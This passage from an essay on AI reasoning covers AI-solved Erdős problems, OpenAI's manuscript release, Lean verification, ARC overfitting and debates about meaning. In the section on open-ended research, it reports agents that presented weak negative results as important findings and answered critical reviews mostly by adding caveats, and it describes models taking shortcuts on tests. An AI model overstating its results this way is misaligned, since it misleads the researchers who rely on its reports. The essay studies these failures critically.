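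The number of solved problems has since grown quickly. By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the test's results page. Many of the solutions came from a large set of manuscripts OpenAI released on 6 October. Bloom chose the problems in August, so OpenAI could not have improved this result by selecting easy ones afterwards.

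The rest of that release is harder to judge. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups. The number of problems is useful because companies often announce successes without saying how many attempts failed. But 372 out of 4,000 is not a success rate, since one group can contain several results and OpenAI decided which results were significant enough to publish.

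According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. We can be confident that a result with a Lean proof is true if the Lean version states the problem correctly. Mathematicians still have to check the other results, and OpenAI accepts that some may contain errors, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the release includes a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in computer science, and that mathematicians had not confirmed the proof.

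### Research without a fixed target

Unlike an Erdős problem, most research questions don't come with a precise statement of what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers about AI and gave each one to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing power for experiments, and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers, having spent months on the same questions, then reviewed what the agents wrote.

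The agents did all the programming without help and suggested directions close to those the human authors had taken. But the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as important findings. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half the money unspent.

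The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and there were only two papers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw almost all the same failures, but they did not test Astra. Other AI-written papers have passed blind peer review, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because a developer can submit many papers and mention only the successes, and reviewers disagree a lot. When the organisers of one leading conference had two committees review the same papers, they found that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

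The agents' failure to produce a good paper does not show that they did not understand AI research, since most people who understand the subject could not produce one in six days either. Their response to criticism is more revealing. During the work, they asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and these systems found many of the problems that the human authors later raised. The agents mostly added caveats and carried on with the same experiments. GPT-4o did something similar on a smaller scale when it recognised that its own word did not rhyme.

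### Practice, search and uneven ability

Sceptics can reply that models owe their success on new problems to heavy training on similar ones, which is quite plausible for ARC. Mondorf and colleagues list several programs that generate ARC puzzles automatically, including one that makes new examples of all 400 original training puzzles. Beger and colleagues also found signs, in preliminary experiments, that models had overfitted to the digits that usually represent colours in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. If so, the rise from 3.0% to 92.5% may partly reflect skill that developers produced by adding training data, which is the kind of progress Chollet wanted his test to exclude.

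Practice explains much less of the success on Erdős problems. A model can practise writing proofs in Lean, but it could not practise on close copies of a problem whose solution nobody knew. Nor does practice make a method unsound, since mathematicians also learn by solving thousands of exercises.

Another reply is that the models search through many possibilities while an automatic check rejects the wrong ones. ARC puzzles allow this, because a system can write a program for a possible rule and check whether it reproduces the puzzle's examples. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, reports that the best results have come from systems that generate programs and also adapt to each puzzle. In mathematics, the proof assistant Lean can check each proof a model proposes.

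But checking candidates helps only if one of them is right. If a proof has 50 steps, with ten choices at each, there are 10⁵⁰ possible proofs, and a computer that tested a billion a second would need about 3 × 10³³ years to try them all. Astra disproved one of the conjectures in five hours for $47, so it must have been proposing steps far better than random ones. It may have done so with a learned sense of which ideas tend to work together. Scientific American describes one of Astra's earlier results this way, as the work of a very patient system that joined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, still called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Mathematicians combine old ideas too, so this reply is a stronger reason to doubt the model's originality than its ability to reason.

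Search with checking helps to explain why ability is so uneven. Lean can check every attempt at an Erdős problem, whereas the research agents could learn only from other models' opinions that their datasets were too small to settle the question. But comparisons between tasks need care because the studies used different models. Astra settled a conjecture from 1931, while the models that failed to count coloured shapes were much smaller. Ability was also uneven within one study, where the best of those smaller models got 83% of the grids right in puzzles about the centre of a shape or grid, but 33% in puzzles about counting. A person who did so well on the first kind would be unlikely to find the second so hard.

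### The shortcut view and reference

The mathematical results refute the claim that stored answers and superficial clues account for all of a model's success. A model might guess from a conjecture's wording that it is false, much as BERT used the word "not" to pick answers, but such a clue can't give it a disproof that passes Lean. The formally checked results would be enough to show this even if mathematicians found mistakes in every manuscript without a formal proof.

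These successes do not refute the more modest claim that models often take shortcuts when a test allows it, since a model that can find a valid proof may still use an unsound rule on other problems. ConceptARC gives direct evidence that good reasoning models took such shortcuts in 2025.

Neither kind of test shows whether a model knows what its words refer to. The rule of an ARC puzzle would usually still work if we swapped red and blue throughout, and a model that receives the colours as digits need not know what red looks like. Lean checks a proof about points in a plane without any connection to real points, and the proof would still be valid if we replaced each point with a pair of numbers. Someone who thinks conceptual role is enough for meaning can say that Astra understands the mathematical words it uses, since the meaning of those words may consist mostly of their relations to one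 another. Bender and Koller can accept every proof and still hold that text alone cannot teach a system what its words refer to.
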